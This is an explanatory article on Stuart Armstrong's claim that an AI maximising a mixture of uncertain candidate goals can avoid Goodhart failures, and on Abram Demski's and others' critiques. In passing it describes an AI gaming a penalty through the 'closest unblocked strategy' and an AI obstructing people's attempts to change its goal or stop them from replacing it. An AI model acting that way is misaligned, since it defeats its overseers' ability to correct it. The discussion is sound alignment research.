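# Stuart Armstrong's argument that uncertainty about values can prevent Goodhart failures

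## Goodhart's law and what Armstrong claims

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises hard for the measure itself. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Later writers have applied the idea so widely that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suspect the term has become ambiguous.

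The law matters in AI safety because researchers often model an AI as an optimiser, a system that looks for the actions that score highest on a function its designers gave it. If that function is imperfect, a stronger AI will be better at finding its flaws. One natural remedy is to restrain the optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for instance, treats some gap between the function and the designers' intentions as inevitable in general-purpose AI, and concludes that such systems need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

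In a series of posts between 2018 and 2021, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued instead that an AI can keep maximising at full strength, as long as what it maximises includes people's uncertainty about what they want.

### The nail factory

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) uses the example of a nail factory. U is the number of true nails the factory produces, and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. In an ordinary factory, U and V rise together because a nail is a straight piece of metal. But suppose a powerful agent runs the factory to maximise V. As it gains control over more of the world's metal production, V keeps rising while U falls sharply, because a bare rod adds as much to V as a nail does.

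Here U is the true goal, which is what people want, and V is the proxy that the AI has to maximise. Both are utility functions, which assign a number to every possible history of the world, with higher numbers for better histories. An agent is seldom certain what its actions will lead to, so in the standard theory it maximises expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the largest total. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 nails has an expected utility of 100 nails, so the agent would choose a certain 150 nails instead. The same calculation works when the agent is unsure about the goal rather than the outcome, and Armstrong's argument depends on this.

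Armstrong separates two meanings of the law. The weaker is only that U and V differ. The stronger is that maximising V leaves U lower than some default course of action would have. The stronger version is the one that frightens people, but it is not true of functions in general. Armstrong shows this with a deliberately odd goal, 2V − U, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The proxy V differs from this goal by exactly as much as it differs from U, but in the opposite direction. Yet an agent that maximises V does very well on this goal. Suppose the factory goes from making only 1,000 nails to making a million rods and no nails. U falls from 1,000 to zero, while 2V − U rises from 1,000 to two million.

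We know that nobody wants 2V − U, but an AI that has only V lacks this information. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues more generally that people fear the results of optimising a proxy because they implicitly know something important about their goals that they have failed to include in it. The obvious next step is to add that knowledge to the proxy.

### Four kinds of failure

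In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and he and David Manheim described them more formally the following year. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value also selects for noise that inflates the proxy, and the goal value is lower than the proxy suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with any inexact measure. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual situations where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. They give the example of wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground and above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learnt near the ground is wrong higher up.

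In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher might alter students' grades without the students learning any more. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

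Armstrong's argument applies mainly to regressional and extremal Goodhart. He thinks regressional Goodhart often feels tractable because, in those cases, the average of the possible goals is almost the same function as the most likely one, so even a crude method does well. He attributes some extremal failures to candidate goals that can reach enormous values in unforeseen situations, and he proposes rescaling the candidates to address these failures.

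Armstrong had much less to offer on the other two kinds. He first made the argument in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), where a commenter objected that it left out causal errors and cases where the relationship between known variables changes under optimisation. Armstrong replied that an AI that expects such a change, and whose utility function includes that expectation, will optimise more conservatively. He did not address the causal errors. When asked how his model dealt with adversarial agents, he replied, "It doesn't, not really."

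The labels do not always fit his examples neatly. Garrabrant's co-author read the nail-factory post as a discussion of regressional Goodhart, though a factory that uses up the world's metal looks at least as much like extremal Goodhart.

### A company's measure and an AI's aim

Goodhart's law is most familiar from cases where people set targets for other people, and Armstrong thinks the AI case differs in a way that helps. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) starts with the example of a company whose owners want it to succeed. The manager knows roughly what success means, but it is hard to measure, so the owners reward the manager for raising the share price. The manager has aims of their own, and this reward brings those aims closer to the owners'. A long, carefully hedged description of success would work no better, because a manager who knows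 more than the owners and wants something else would only find more room in it for misbehaviour.

With an AI, the main difficulty is defining U rather than measuring it. More importantly, an AI that maximises V has no other aim that V must restrain. The designers can therefore give it a complicated goal without worrying that it will abuse the complications. That goal can include their best guess at U and everything they know about how unreliable the guess is. Armstrong writes the resulting V as the best guess plus a term Δ, which encodes that the guess is only an example of what imperfect minds came up with.

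This changes how the AI should treat corrections. Suppose its designers see it doing something harmful and add an order not to do it. An AI that takes the order literally will do almost exactly what it was going to do anyway, narrowly avoiding the forbidden act. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the title. In Armstrong's illustration, a robot penalized for running over a baby crushes some vases instead. If the AI takes the order as evidence about the sort of thing its designers want it to avoid, it has a reason to be careful with the vases too. Armstrong points out that image classifiers already do something similar. A network trained on photographs of dogs treats them as examples of a larger, vaguer class, not as the only photographs that show dogs.

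Armstrong's argument assumes that V really is the AI's aim. A system that learns its behaviour from rewards may instead come to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Its designers would then be in a position similar to the owners', because they would have a measure of its behaviour but wouldn't know its aim.

### The thesis and its conditions

In his 2018 post, Armstrong replied to people who wanted to abandon expected utility maximisation because of Goodhart's law. He argued that ordinary maximisation can work fine if it properly accounts for all our uncertainty and knowledge. He states this thesis most strongly in the last lines of his April 2019 post, where he says that if we do the accounting well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

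Armstrong set out a procedure for this accounting. The designers give the AI their best estimate of U and encode the doubts they know they have about it. The AI then observes their behaviour, works out how well they encoded those doubts, and adjusts the encoded doubts to match. The process repeats for other types of doubt. Much depends on the AI's own adjustment, because people are overconfident about their values and stay overconfident even when they try to correct for it. Armstrong also wanted the AI to allow for doubts that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the insight that human value is fragile is fairly recent, and before someone articulated it, nobody could have told an AI to be uncertain about how fragile it is.

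The forum contributor Wei Dai asked what this meant concretely, starting with what kind of mathematical object the encoded uncertainty was supposed to be. Armstrong conceded that the procedure was aspirational and underdeveloped, and said his main point was that Goodhart can be defeated in certain circumstances. He did not expect the AI to assemble the best possible U. It was enough for the AI to avoid maximising a narrow V, to have uncertainty wide enough to include a decent U, and not to behave too badly. This claim is much more modest than the post's closing line, and is probably the fairer statement of what the post supports.

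By December 2019 Armstrong had spelled out "doing it well" as four conditions. He concluded in *When Goodharting is optimal* that we should not unduly fear Goodhart effects if all four hold.

1. The AI maximises a Bayesian mixture of the candidate goals, and not the single likeliest candidate. The mixture is their probability-weighted average, p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …, maximised as one function. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An action worth 1 to the likeliest and nothing to the others scores 0.4 in the mixture, and an action worth nothing to the likeliest and 1 to both others scores 0.6. An AI that consults only the likeliest goal takes the first action.

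2. An ideal goal is among the candidates, and its probability carries no special penalty. Proxies tend to be too simple, and they leave out crucial features of what people want. Any learning method that favours simple hypotheses, openly or not, will therefore rate the ideal goal below unsuitable rivals. In the extreme case the ideal goal is missing from the list altogether.

3. The candidates are on a common scale. Some goals are much easier to score highly on than others: it takes less to increase a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" than to give people such lives. Without rescaling, the AI pours its effort into whichever goals are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong says that the standard ways of rescaling introduce small distortions of their own but remove this problem entirely.

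4. If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the learning process includes that fact explicitly. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with ordinary amounts of both, yet a goal that simply adds the two up may rate them equally.

Armstrong thought the presence of an unpenalised ideal goal was the hardest of these conditions to ensure. Designers can decide to use a mixture and can choose a scale, but they cannot check whether a list of candidates includes a goal they are unable to write down. Diminishing returns may be nearly as difficult. Flo, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought them especially hard to predict. Rohin Shah added in the same exchange that the post deals with an AI that cannot learn any more about the true goal. Shah argued that when an AI can learn more, settling on the most likely goal or on the average is almost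 always worse than learning, and Armstrong agreed. The conditions therefore describe how to act on the uncertainty that remains after learning has stopped.

Armstrong acknowledged the main limit of his argument in July 2021, when he wrote that Goodhart's problem will always remain if the AI's goal misses some of the key variables. For example, if the goal mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two quantities will make the AI care whether people are happy. Averaging such functions does not help, because the result is still a function of GDP and survival. Armstrong had already asked in 2018 what would happen if nobody could give the AI a list of the variables people might care about. The 2021 qualification considerably narrows his April 2019 claim, because uncertainty protects people from errors about how much the listed variables matter but not from leaving variables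 off the list.

### Who wrote what

Most of this debate took place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers post and discuss arguments. Most of the dates here come from the index of posts in LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*. Garrabrant's taxonomy appeared on 30 December 2017. Armstrong first stated his thesis on 27 August 2018 and put it most strongly on 3 April 2019. Abram Demski replied to the April post on 3 June with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the main critical response. The nail factory example appeared on 21 October 2019 and the four conditions on 19 December. Armstrong's comparison of the Bayesian mixture with more conservative rules, which contains the concession about missing variables, appeared on 16 July 2021.

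By then he had been working for almost a year on the gap that the concession describes. On 27 August 2020 he introduced model splintering, which happens when an AI moves to a new model of the world in which a concept or goal no longer has one clear meaning. He pursued the idea with Rebecca Gorman, who had also done research at the University of Oxford, according to Fortune (2023). They founded Aligned AI, which EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes as a benefit corporation launched in February 2022 to reduce existential risk through value extrapolation, the extension of a goal from one model of the world to another. That March, Armstrong's *We're Aligned AI, AMA* introduced the company as an Oxford-based startup for applied alignment research that meant to pass its solutions on to whoever was building powerful AI.

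Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, which readers often group with these posts, closes a separate sequence that Steiner began on 26 August 2021. Steiner's view is close to Armstrong's, and in the comments he credits Armstrong with several of the ideas, but he denies that people have a single set of true values for an AI to find.

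## Why a mixture of possible goals can act more cautiously than one proxy

### A thousand variables, of which a hundred matter

Armstrong's earliest example of a cautious maximiser is the model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. It has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at zero. The AI knows that people care about five specific variables and exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, and putting x units into a variable raises that variable to √x, so each further unit adds less than the one before.

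Suppose the proxy is the average of the five known variables. The AI then puts 200 units into each, which raises each to √200, or about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that generalises this result. If raising any feature of the world takes resources, then maximising a proxy that rewards only some features pushes all the others down to their lowest possible values.

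The AI does better if the designers also tell it that the hidden hundred exist. They define V as the average of all 105 variables that people care about. The AI cannot calculate this average, but it can calculate its expected value by giving each unknown variable a tenth of the weight of a known one. Spending another unit of the budget on a variable that has already received x units raises it by about 1/(2√x), so the best split makes each known variable ten times as high as each unknown one, at about 8.2 and 0.82. Two-thirds of the budget goes to variables that the AI would otherwise have ignored.

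Armstrong thought this version still left out people's knowledge that losing a single important thing can spoil the rest. He therefore tried defining V as the lowest of the 105 variables. Any unknown variable might be the lowest one that matters, so the AI spreads its budget evenly, putting just under one unit into each variable.

| What the AI maximises | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
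|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected lowest of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This caution depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If every unit added the same amount, however many came before it, an AI maximising the expected average would put its whole budget into the five known variables, because a unit there counts for ten times as much as a unit elsewhere.

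Averages and minimums differ most clearly when Armstrong makes some of the unknown variables, which he calls stiff, much harder to raise. An AI that maximises the expected average leaves the stiff variables barely above zero. An AI that maximises the expected minimum neglects them only when there are few, since there is a chance that people care about none of them. When there are 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the AI raises all the variables together, even though each ends up lower. Armstrong adds that a softened minimum would also work and allow less conservative trade-offs.

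This caution wastes resources. The AI that maximises the expected average uses 600 of its 1,000 units on variables that nobody cares about. If it knew which 100 mattered, it could raise all 105 to about 3.1. In the comments on Armstrong's April 2019 post, Wei Dai argued that an AI whose goal stays vague for ever might waste astronomical resources on values that people could have had but don't. It might also obstruct people's efforts to settle their own values, Wei Dai added, since they would then want to change its goal. Armstrong accepted the waste as a known loss that avoids a likely disaster, and thought it especially acceptable if human values have diminishing returns, as he believes they do. He had no answer to the problem of obstruction, and said that the approach was not a design for an AI that accepts correction.

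### The robot that goes left

A second example isolates the effect of diminishing returns. Armstrong imagines a robot in a row of three squares, which can stay put or move one square each turn. One candidate goal gives a reward of 1 for each turn in the left square, the other gives the same reward for the right square, and neither rewards the centre. The robot assigns the left goal a probability of 50.1% and the right goal 49.9%. The expected reward per turn is therefore 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so the robot goes left and stays there forever.

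Armstrong calls this behaviour optimal, although it looks like a Goodhart failure because a tiny difference in probability makes the right-hand goal irrelevant. Suppose the right-hand goal is the correct one, and the designers must choose the robot's rule before they know which goal it will find likelier. If each goal has an equal chance of being the likelier one, a robot that maximises the likelier goal will spend half its turns in the right-hand square, on average. A robot that shuttles between the two ends will be there only one turn in four, because it keeps crossing the centre. The designers would regret choosing the maximising rule only after learning that the robot had found the left-hand goal likelier.

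Armstrong then adds very slightly diminishing returns. After n turns in a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. If the robot discounts later rewards, which ensures that a best plan exists, it now keeps returning to both squares forever, for any two nonzero probabilities.

Mildly diminishing returns protect a goal that is nearly as likely as its rival, but the guarantee does little for an unlikely one. With natural logarithms and probabilities of 90% for the left and 10% for the right, a first turn on the right becomes worth more than another on the left only after about 3,000 turns on the left. With 99% and 1%, it takes more than 10⁴² turns.

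The candidate goals still need a common scale. Otherwise, a goal with a probability of 1% could count as much as one that is certain, just because its units are a hundred times as large. One commenter noticed that diminishing returns can distort that scale, because candidates whose returns diminish slowly will dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those candidates too.

Even goals with constant returns can lead to a compromise if a good one is available. Suppose another square scores 0.7 on the left goal and 0.5 on the right. Its expected value is about 0.60, more than 0.501, so the robot settles there and partly satisfies the right goal. But if the extra square scores 1.5 on the left goal and −0.1 on the right, its expected value is about 0.70, and the robot chooses it even though this is worse for the right goal than doing nothing.

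Armstrong explains this using the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. If the boundary is rounded, compromise policies serve all the goals fairly well, and a small error in the probabilities assigned to the goals has little effect. The same error can send the AI from one extreme to the other if the boundary is flat. He expects flat boundaries mostly between antagonistic goals, such as keeping people happy and the negative utilitarian goal of minimising suffering.

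### Knowing only that the proxy fails

In these examples the AI knows a good deal about the possible goals. *All I know is Goodhart* is about how much an AI can do if it knows only that maximising its proxy is harmful.

Let W be the error in the proxy V, so that the true goal is U = V + W. The AI knows V but not W. If it has no idea which way the proxy errs, it treats each possible W as being as likely as its opposite, −W. The errors then cancel in the average, so the AI maximises V just as it would if it were certain that V was correct.

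Now add the fact that maximising V produces less U than some default policy. Writing E(U | policy) for the expected value of U under a policy, this means

E(U | maximise V) < E(U | default).

Replacing U with V + W and rearranging gives

E(W | default) − E(W | maximise V) > E(V | maximise V) − E(V | default).

The right-hand side, C, is the extra V that the AI gets by maximising V. Armstrong's argument depends on C never being negative. This means that if W satisfies the inequality, its opposite, −W, violates it, so the new fact rules out at least half of the candidates. In the nail factory, the default gives 1,000 nails, and maximising V gives a million rods and no nails, so C is 999,000. For the real goal, W is zero under the default and minus a million under the maximising policy, a difference of a million, which is more than C. The odd goal 2V − U has the opposite W, so it violates the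 inequality.

The remaining candidates no longer cancel out. Their average also satisfies the inequality, so an AI that maximises V plus this average ranks the default above the V-maximising policy and will not follow that policy. Armstrong points out that a more powerful AI can gain more V, which makes C larger and the restriction tighter.

But the inequality compares only two policies. A commenter objected that, unless W has some known structure, the AI can find a very different policy that also scores extremely high on V and escapes the penalty. For example, if the AI has learnt only that rods are a mistake, the factory might turn the world's metal into wire. Armstrong conceded, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". The commenter suggested extending the restriction to every policy that does too well on V, but suspected this would just be a complicated way of telling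 the AI to stop at a good enough score.

Another commenter showed how hard it is to know when to stop raising a proxy. Suppose the true goal is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together cannot exceed 20. At x = 2 and y = 10, the true goal's value is 22. Raising x to 10 increases that value to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y to zero and lowers it to 20. An AI that knows the proxy omits one term still cannot tell when to stop, because that depends on how valuable the missing term is and how soon the resources run out.

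Knowing more about the proxy's error helps considerably. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, examines cases where the size of the error varies at random from action to action. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a good action. As the score rises, the expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the average for all actions, so an AI that knows this chooses an action with a moderately high score. The team also found that wrong beliefs about the errors can bring Goodhart's law back.

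### Losing the true goal to a majority

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski asked why it should be safe to optimise an average of several goals that are not quite right if it is dangerous to optimise one such goal, since the average is also a goal that is not quite right.

Demski's more precise objection is that the true goal's weight in the mixture sets the rate at which the AI will trade that goal against the others, but doesn't reserve any resources for it. If every candidate goal is scored from 0 to 1 and the true goal has weight w, an action that takes the true goal from 1 to 0 and all the others from 0 to 1 changes the mixture by (1 − w) − w. This is positive whenever w is below one half, so the AI would sacrifice the true goal entirely. The true goal is guaranteed some consideration only if w is above one half.

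Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If the true goal falls steeply when a key variable is lost, and the mixture includes this fact, the damage will probably be limited.

Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a combined weight of 0.9. The AI then refuses to sacrifice the true goal only if that goal's loss is more than nine times the others' average gain. If returns are constant and every goal stands at 0.5, lowering the true goal to 0 and raising the others to 1 subtracts 0.05 from the weighted total and adds 0.45, so the AI goes ahead. If returns diminish so quickly that every goal already stands at 0.95, the same action subtracts 0.095 and adds only 0.045, so the AI refuses.

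Armstrong's model with the minimum passes this test easily. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. Abandoning one lowers V from about 1 to 0 if people care about it and raises V by about 0.0005 if they don't, so the loss is about 2,000 times the gain.

The reply is therefore right about the model, but a steep loss is not enough by itself to protect the true goal. If all the candidates share a scale from 0 to 1, the true goal can never lose more than 1. At weight 0.1, it is safe only if the others have less than about a ninth of the scale left to gain. So some outcome must nearly satisfy almost all of the candidates at once. Demski thought this might partly hold, because plausible candidates must all fit the same evidence about people and so should overlap, but doubted that they would overlap enough.

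A mixture of candidate goals may not keep a strong optimiser cautious. The candidates agree about familiar plans, on which people have given feedback, but disagree much more about plans for situations unlike those the AI has learnt from. There are also far more unfamiliar plans to search, and among them the AI may find one that scores extremely well on most candidates and terribly on the true goal. A commenter suggested that the AI would ask people about such a plan before acting, because the answer is valuable if the plan scores very badly on even one candidate. Demski agreed that the AI would investigate, but only until further investigation was no longer worthwhile, and it would then optimise whatever mixture was left.

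Demski also mentioned, without endorsing it, that the AI could multiply the candidates together, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them up. It would then never reduce any candidate to zero, because that would make the whole product zero, but it could still come close. If the true goal had a weight of 0.1, the AI would accept a cut in it to just over 1/512 of its former level in return for doubling all the others.

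### Mixture or worst case

A more direct way to protect the true goal is to choose the action whose lowest score across all the candidate goals is highest. In July 2021 Armstrong compared this worst-case rule with the mixture, using three kinds of variable. Valuable variables simply add up. Necessary ones, such as the existence of conscious minds, must all hold, or the valuable ones count for nothing. Others, such as suffering, become disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction, with a penalty that grows exponentially. The AI has a list of possible variables of each kind and knows how many on each list are genuine, but not which.

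Suppose there are 20 suspected necessities, and two are genuine. Letting one fail lowers the mixture's score by a tenth of the total from the valuable variables, because there is a one-in-ten chance that it was genuine, but it lowers the worst-case score by that whole total. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion suspected necessities is genuine, and the worst-case rule still requires the AI to protect all of them. The rule can also make the AI reckless. If one suspected necessity has already failed, the worst-case score no longer counts the valuable variables, so the AI would give up almost all of them for a tiny chance of restoring it.

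The mixture can still work if its designers make some mistakes. If they misjudge how many variables are truly necessary, a penalty changes in size but stays in place. But if they list a necessary variable as merely valuable, the AI may sacrifice it and lose everything.

Armstrong concluded that any good reason for preferring the worst-case rule can be built into the mixture. If someone objects that the mixture causes a problem, the designers can ask how bad the problem is and what they would give up to avoid it, then add the answer to the goal. He acknowledged that he had not fully proved this, and that the worst-case rule might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to account for all their preferences.

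That last concession matters more than Armstrong's argument suggests. Designers can build a reason into the mixture only if they can state it. The worst-case rule ignores the candidates' probabilities, so it still protects an unlikely goal when the designers have unknowingly misjudged its probability. They could add a general allowance for such errors but would have to guess its size.

The worst-case approach also has drawbacks. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes a more developed version, an agent with an adjustable level of pessimism. A more pessimistic agent is more reluctant to do anything unprecedented, but it needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to earn more reward than a human would.

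### Opponents and random choice

In all these comparisons, no one is trying to exploit the AI's ignorance. One commenter on the 2021 post asked what happens when an opponent chooses which variables matter. For example, a vehicle has to cross a minefield, and every route passes over some places that may be mined. The opponent has only a few mines and places them where the vehicle is most likely to hit one. If the driver can predict the placement, or even the probability of each placement, expected utility works as usual. Otherwise the driver needs game theory and has to prepare for the worst placement, which is much like following the worst-case rule.

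A simpler case with two roads and one mine shows the difficulty. A driver who thinks the left road is very slightly safer will always take it. An opponent who can work this out will mine the left road. A driver who tosses a coin meets the mine only half the time, whatever the opponent does. Yet in an ordinary expected utility calculation, the coin toss is worth the average of the two roads' values, which can't exceed the value of the better road. The coin's benefit doesn't appear in this calculation because the mine's position is assumed to be independent of how the driver chooses.

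Armstrong conceded in 2018 that his model does not deal with adversaries. Demski thought that dealing with them seems to require random choice, and that the simple argument for mixtures leaves this out, although Bayesian reasoning in general can accommodate game theory. An adversary could be a person or an optimising process that arises inside the AI's own search for solutions. Designers who want a guarantee that holds in every case may also want to reason as if there were an adversary.

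Demski's example of useful randomness is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed. The AI starts from a base distribution of fairly ordinary actions, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the AI's chance is at most one in 10,000, even if its goal is badly wrong.

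A commenter objected that value is too fragile for this, since even the best 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that the base distribution covers actions, not arrangements of atoms, so the right picture is a robot sending random commands to its motors. Demski liked that the safe amount of optimisation grows with the AI's certainty about its goal. Armstrong wanted to make full-strength maximisation safe by putting uncertainty inside the goal, but Demski suspected that unless that uncertainty is perfectly accurate, it justifies only a limited amount of optimisation.

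## Whether the right goal is among the possibilities

### A robot that allows for human overconfidence

If maximisation is safe only when the AI's uncertainty is accurate, people have to supply accurate uncertainty, and they are bad at it. Armstrong's April 2019 post describes an AI that corrects for their errors. In its example, a robot that spares a baby but crushes some vases is crossing a grid to reach a flag, and it loses points for every turn it takes.

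Armstrong then gives the robot a grid with six types of object of unknown value. People label a few examples, and the robot infers from these that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore means an expected loss of one-sixtieth of the value of a baby. The robot accepts any detour that loses less than that, so it takes a safer path.

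But people also underestimate how many things they value. Suppose that in hindsight they care about one object in three. They start by telling the robot one in twelve. After it crushes too many things, they raise this to one in nine, and after many reminders that they underestimate, they reach one in six and stay there. The robot can see that they are still underestimating, so it moves to one in three by itself. This doubles the expected loss from crushing an unknown object, and the robot now risks crushing only one. Armstrong compares this to the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for the fallacy, but they do better if they look at how long similar projects took.

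The robot has only one number to correct, and that number is already identified. Armstrong pointed out that people might also care only that one object of each type survives, or might value some objects only in pairs. He wanted the AI's model to be large enough to include all such possibilities, but admitted that some human uncertainty might not fit into any model the AI has.

Wei Dai asked about a harder case, in which the designers assign a value of zero to some kind of computation that is in fact terrible, and express no doubt about it. The AI then gives every goal that condemns this computation a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The grid-world robot could reach one in three only because that fraction was already among the ones it considered.

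### Realizability and calibration

Realizability is the assumption that the true goal is one of the candidates. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that Bayesian methods often need this assumption to guarantee good results. Demski also retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart.

The earlier claim was plausible because a Bayesian agent expects that the highest score is partly due to luck and lowers its estimate accordingly, so it does not expect to be disappointed on average. But if the agent's beliefs are wrong, its estimates can stay too high even as evidence accumulates.

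An agent can repeatedly become confident in false hypotheses when the truth is missing from its candidates. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that a coin lands heads a quarter or three-quarters of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds of the three-quarters hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. The agent is more than 99% sure of one false hypothesis whenever heads lead by five, and of the other whenever tails lead by five. With a fair coin, both will happen again and again, so the agent never settles on either.

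Demski distinguishes realizability from calibration. An agent is calibrated if its estimates match what happens on average. Suppose options that an AI rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner learns to lower its ratings of those options, and its top choices are then probably options it had rated just below 0.99. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee such corrections, because a rule about the AI's own errors is hard to express as another hypothesis about the world. Some methods that are not fully Bayesian do guarantee them.

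Calibration largely deals with regressional Goodhart, since an AI that has often seen an estimate prove too high will stop accepting it. But calibration needs many examples, and a strong optimiser looks for extreme options that it has rarely or never seen. Demski concluded that calibrated learning doesn't solve extremal Goodhart.

Armstrong's defenders could answer that once designers have quantified their uncertainty as well as they can, they can do no better than maximise expected value. Demski accepts this if the probabilities exactly match the designers' uncertainty. In practice the probabilities would be approximate, because the AI is a small part of a world too complicated for it to model fully. The defenders would then need to explain what makes an approximation good enough.

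One commenter proposed a weaker requirement than realizability. The true goal can be missing from the list if every plan that is unacceptable under it is also unacceptable under some listed candidate. This suits the worst-case rule, under which a single candidate can be enough to rule out a plan. In a mixture, that candidate also needs enough weight, or a large enough loss, to outweigh the others.

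### Defining the goal by how it is built

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, but thought he could secure it by definition. In his research on human preferences, the correct goal is whatever a specified process constructs from observations of people. The process relies on rules, which he calls normative assumptions, for turning an observation into a change in the estimated values. Once designers have fixed these rules, some goal must result from them, so a large enough set of possible goals will contain the correct one.

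Such rules are necessary because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. A commenter on the April post noted that the best predictive model of a person might be a microscopic physical description, which contains no intentions. An AI that looked only for the best predictor would then have nothing to maximise on the person's behalf.

Armstrong's approach mostly shifts the designers' problem from writing down the ideal goal to writing down a procedure that finds it. If the procedure's normative assumptions are bad, the AI can learn exactly the goal they define and still have the wrong goal. The designers can't check the result against the ideal goal, because they have no independent description of it.

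Armstrong also offered a partial answer to Demski's point about the world's complexity. He argued that people's preferences about their own values are conditional, so the designers only need to define something that will detect each problem when it comes up, rather than foresee them all.

Demski said he had not fully absorbed the idea of a constructed goal, but he still expected methods that don't assume realizability to give a more robust process. Such methods could work without an enormous set of candidates, and they fit better with the fact that people don't exactly have utility functions. Armstrong and Demski agreed that adding information about uncertainty lessens Goodhart's problem, but left open whether it can eliminate the problem.

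### Variables that nobody listed

Armstrong conceded in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that Goodhart's problem remains wherever a key variable is missing, and he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values. This happens because the optimiser will give up any amount of those variables for the smallest gain in the ones its objective includes.

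This is a failure of realizability. The grid-world robot can allow for unlabelled objects because it knows that objects are the kind of thing people value. If people also minded noise but none of the robot's candidate goals mentioned it, a perfect estimate of how many objects matter would still not make the robot quieter. A construction process has the same weakness unless it can add new variables as the AI's knowledge grows, and Armstrong gave this as his reason for working on model splintering.

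### A goal that stays fuzzy

In the comments on the April post, Armstrong explained that by uncertainty he meant a fuzziness in the concepts themselves. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. He compared it to the boundary that an image classifier draws between cats and dogs. Nobody can state where that boundary should run, and the classifier constructs it from examples.

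In response to this explanation, Wei Dai objected that a permanently vague goal wastes resources, and the explanation does make that waste harder to avoid. One commenter on Demski's post suggested telling the AI that people will understand their values better after a period of reflection that is tiny on a cosmic scale, so it should keep its options open until then. That works only if reflection settles what people value, and Armstrong expected some fuzziness to remain permanently. He was working separately on ways to synthesise people's actual values, and saw the fuzzy goal, with its known drawback, as a fallback once that work had gone as far as it could.

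Wei Dai had warned that optimising a fuzzy goal might be a disaster unless people could shut the AI down before it used up much of the universe's resources. The AI's safety would then depend mostly on the shutdown mechanism. This objection seems right for an AI powerful enough to stop people from replacing it, but it has less force for a weaker AI that its designers could still switch off once they had something better.

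Armstrong also doubted that any Bayesian framework describes well how such boundaries are drawn. This is awkward for his thesis, which is about assigning probabilities to goals, because a boundary that the AI constructs for itself is not obviously one of a list of possible answers.

### Doing without true values

Demski questioned whether people have a true utility function. Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, denies that they have any single set of true values, and argues that an AI can learn values without assuming one. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain, one could reach different conclusions about what that person wants, depending on how one chose to model them. For example, in one model of a smoker, each cigarette might be something the smoker wants, and in another it might be a lapse. Armstrong's mixture would give each model's goal a probability, but Steiner thinks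 both models can be acceptable descriptions of the same person, with no fact about which is true.

Steiner calls the usual view Absolute Goodhart: true values are a tiny target and missing it is bad, so teaching values to an AI looks hopeless. On his alternative, Relative Goodhart, we can only compare inferred sets of values with each other. Different models of people start to disagree in very strange states of the world. He argues that these states contain no hidden paradise for an AI with the right values to find, and that the notion of human preferences itself breaks down there. On his view, the AI should therefore avoid pushing the world towards such states. It should also respect people's preferences about how it models them.

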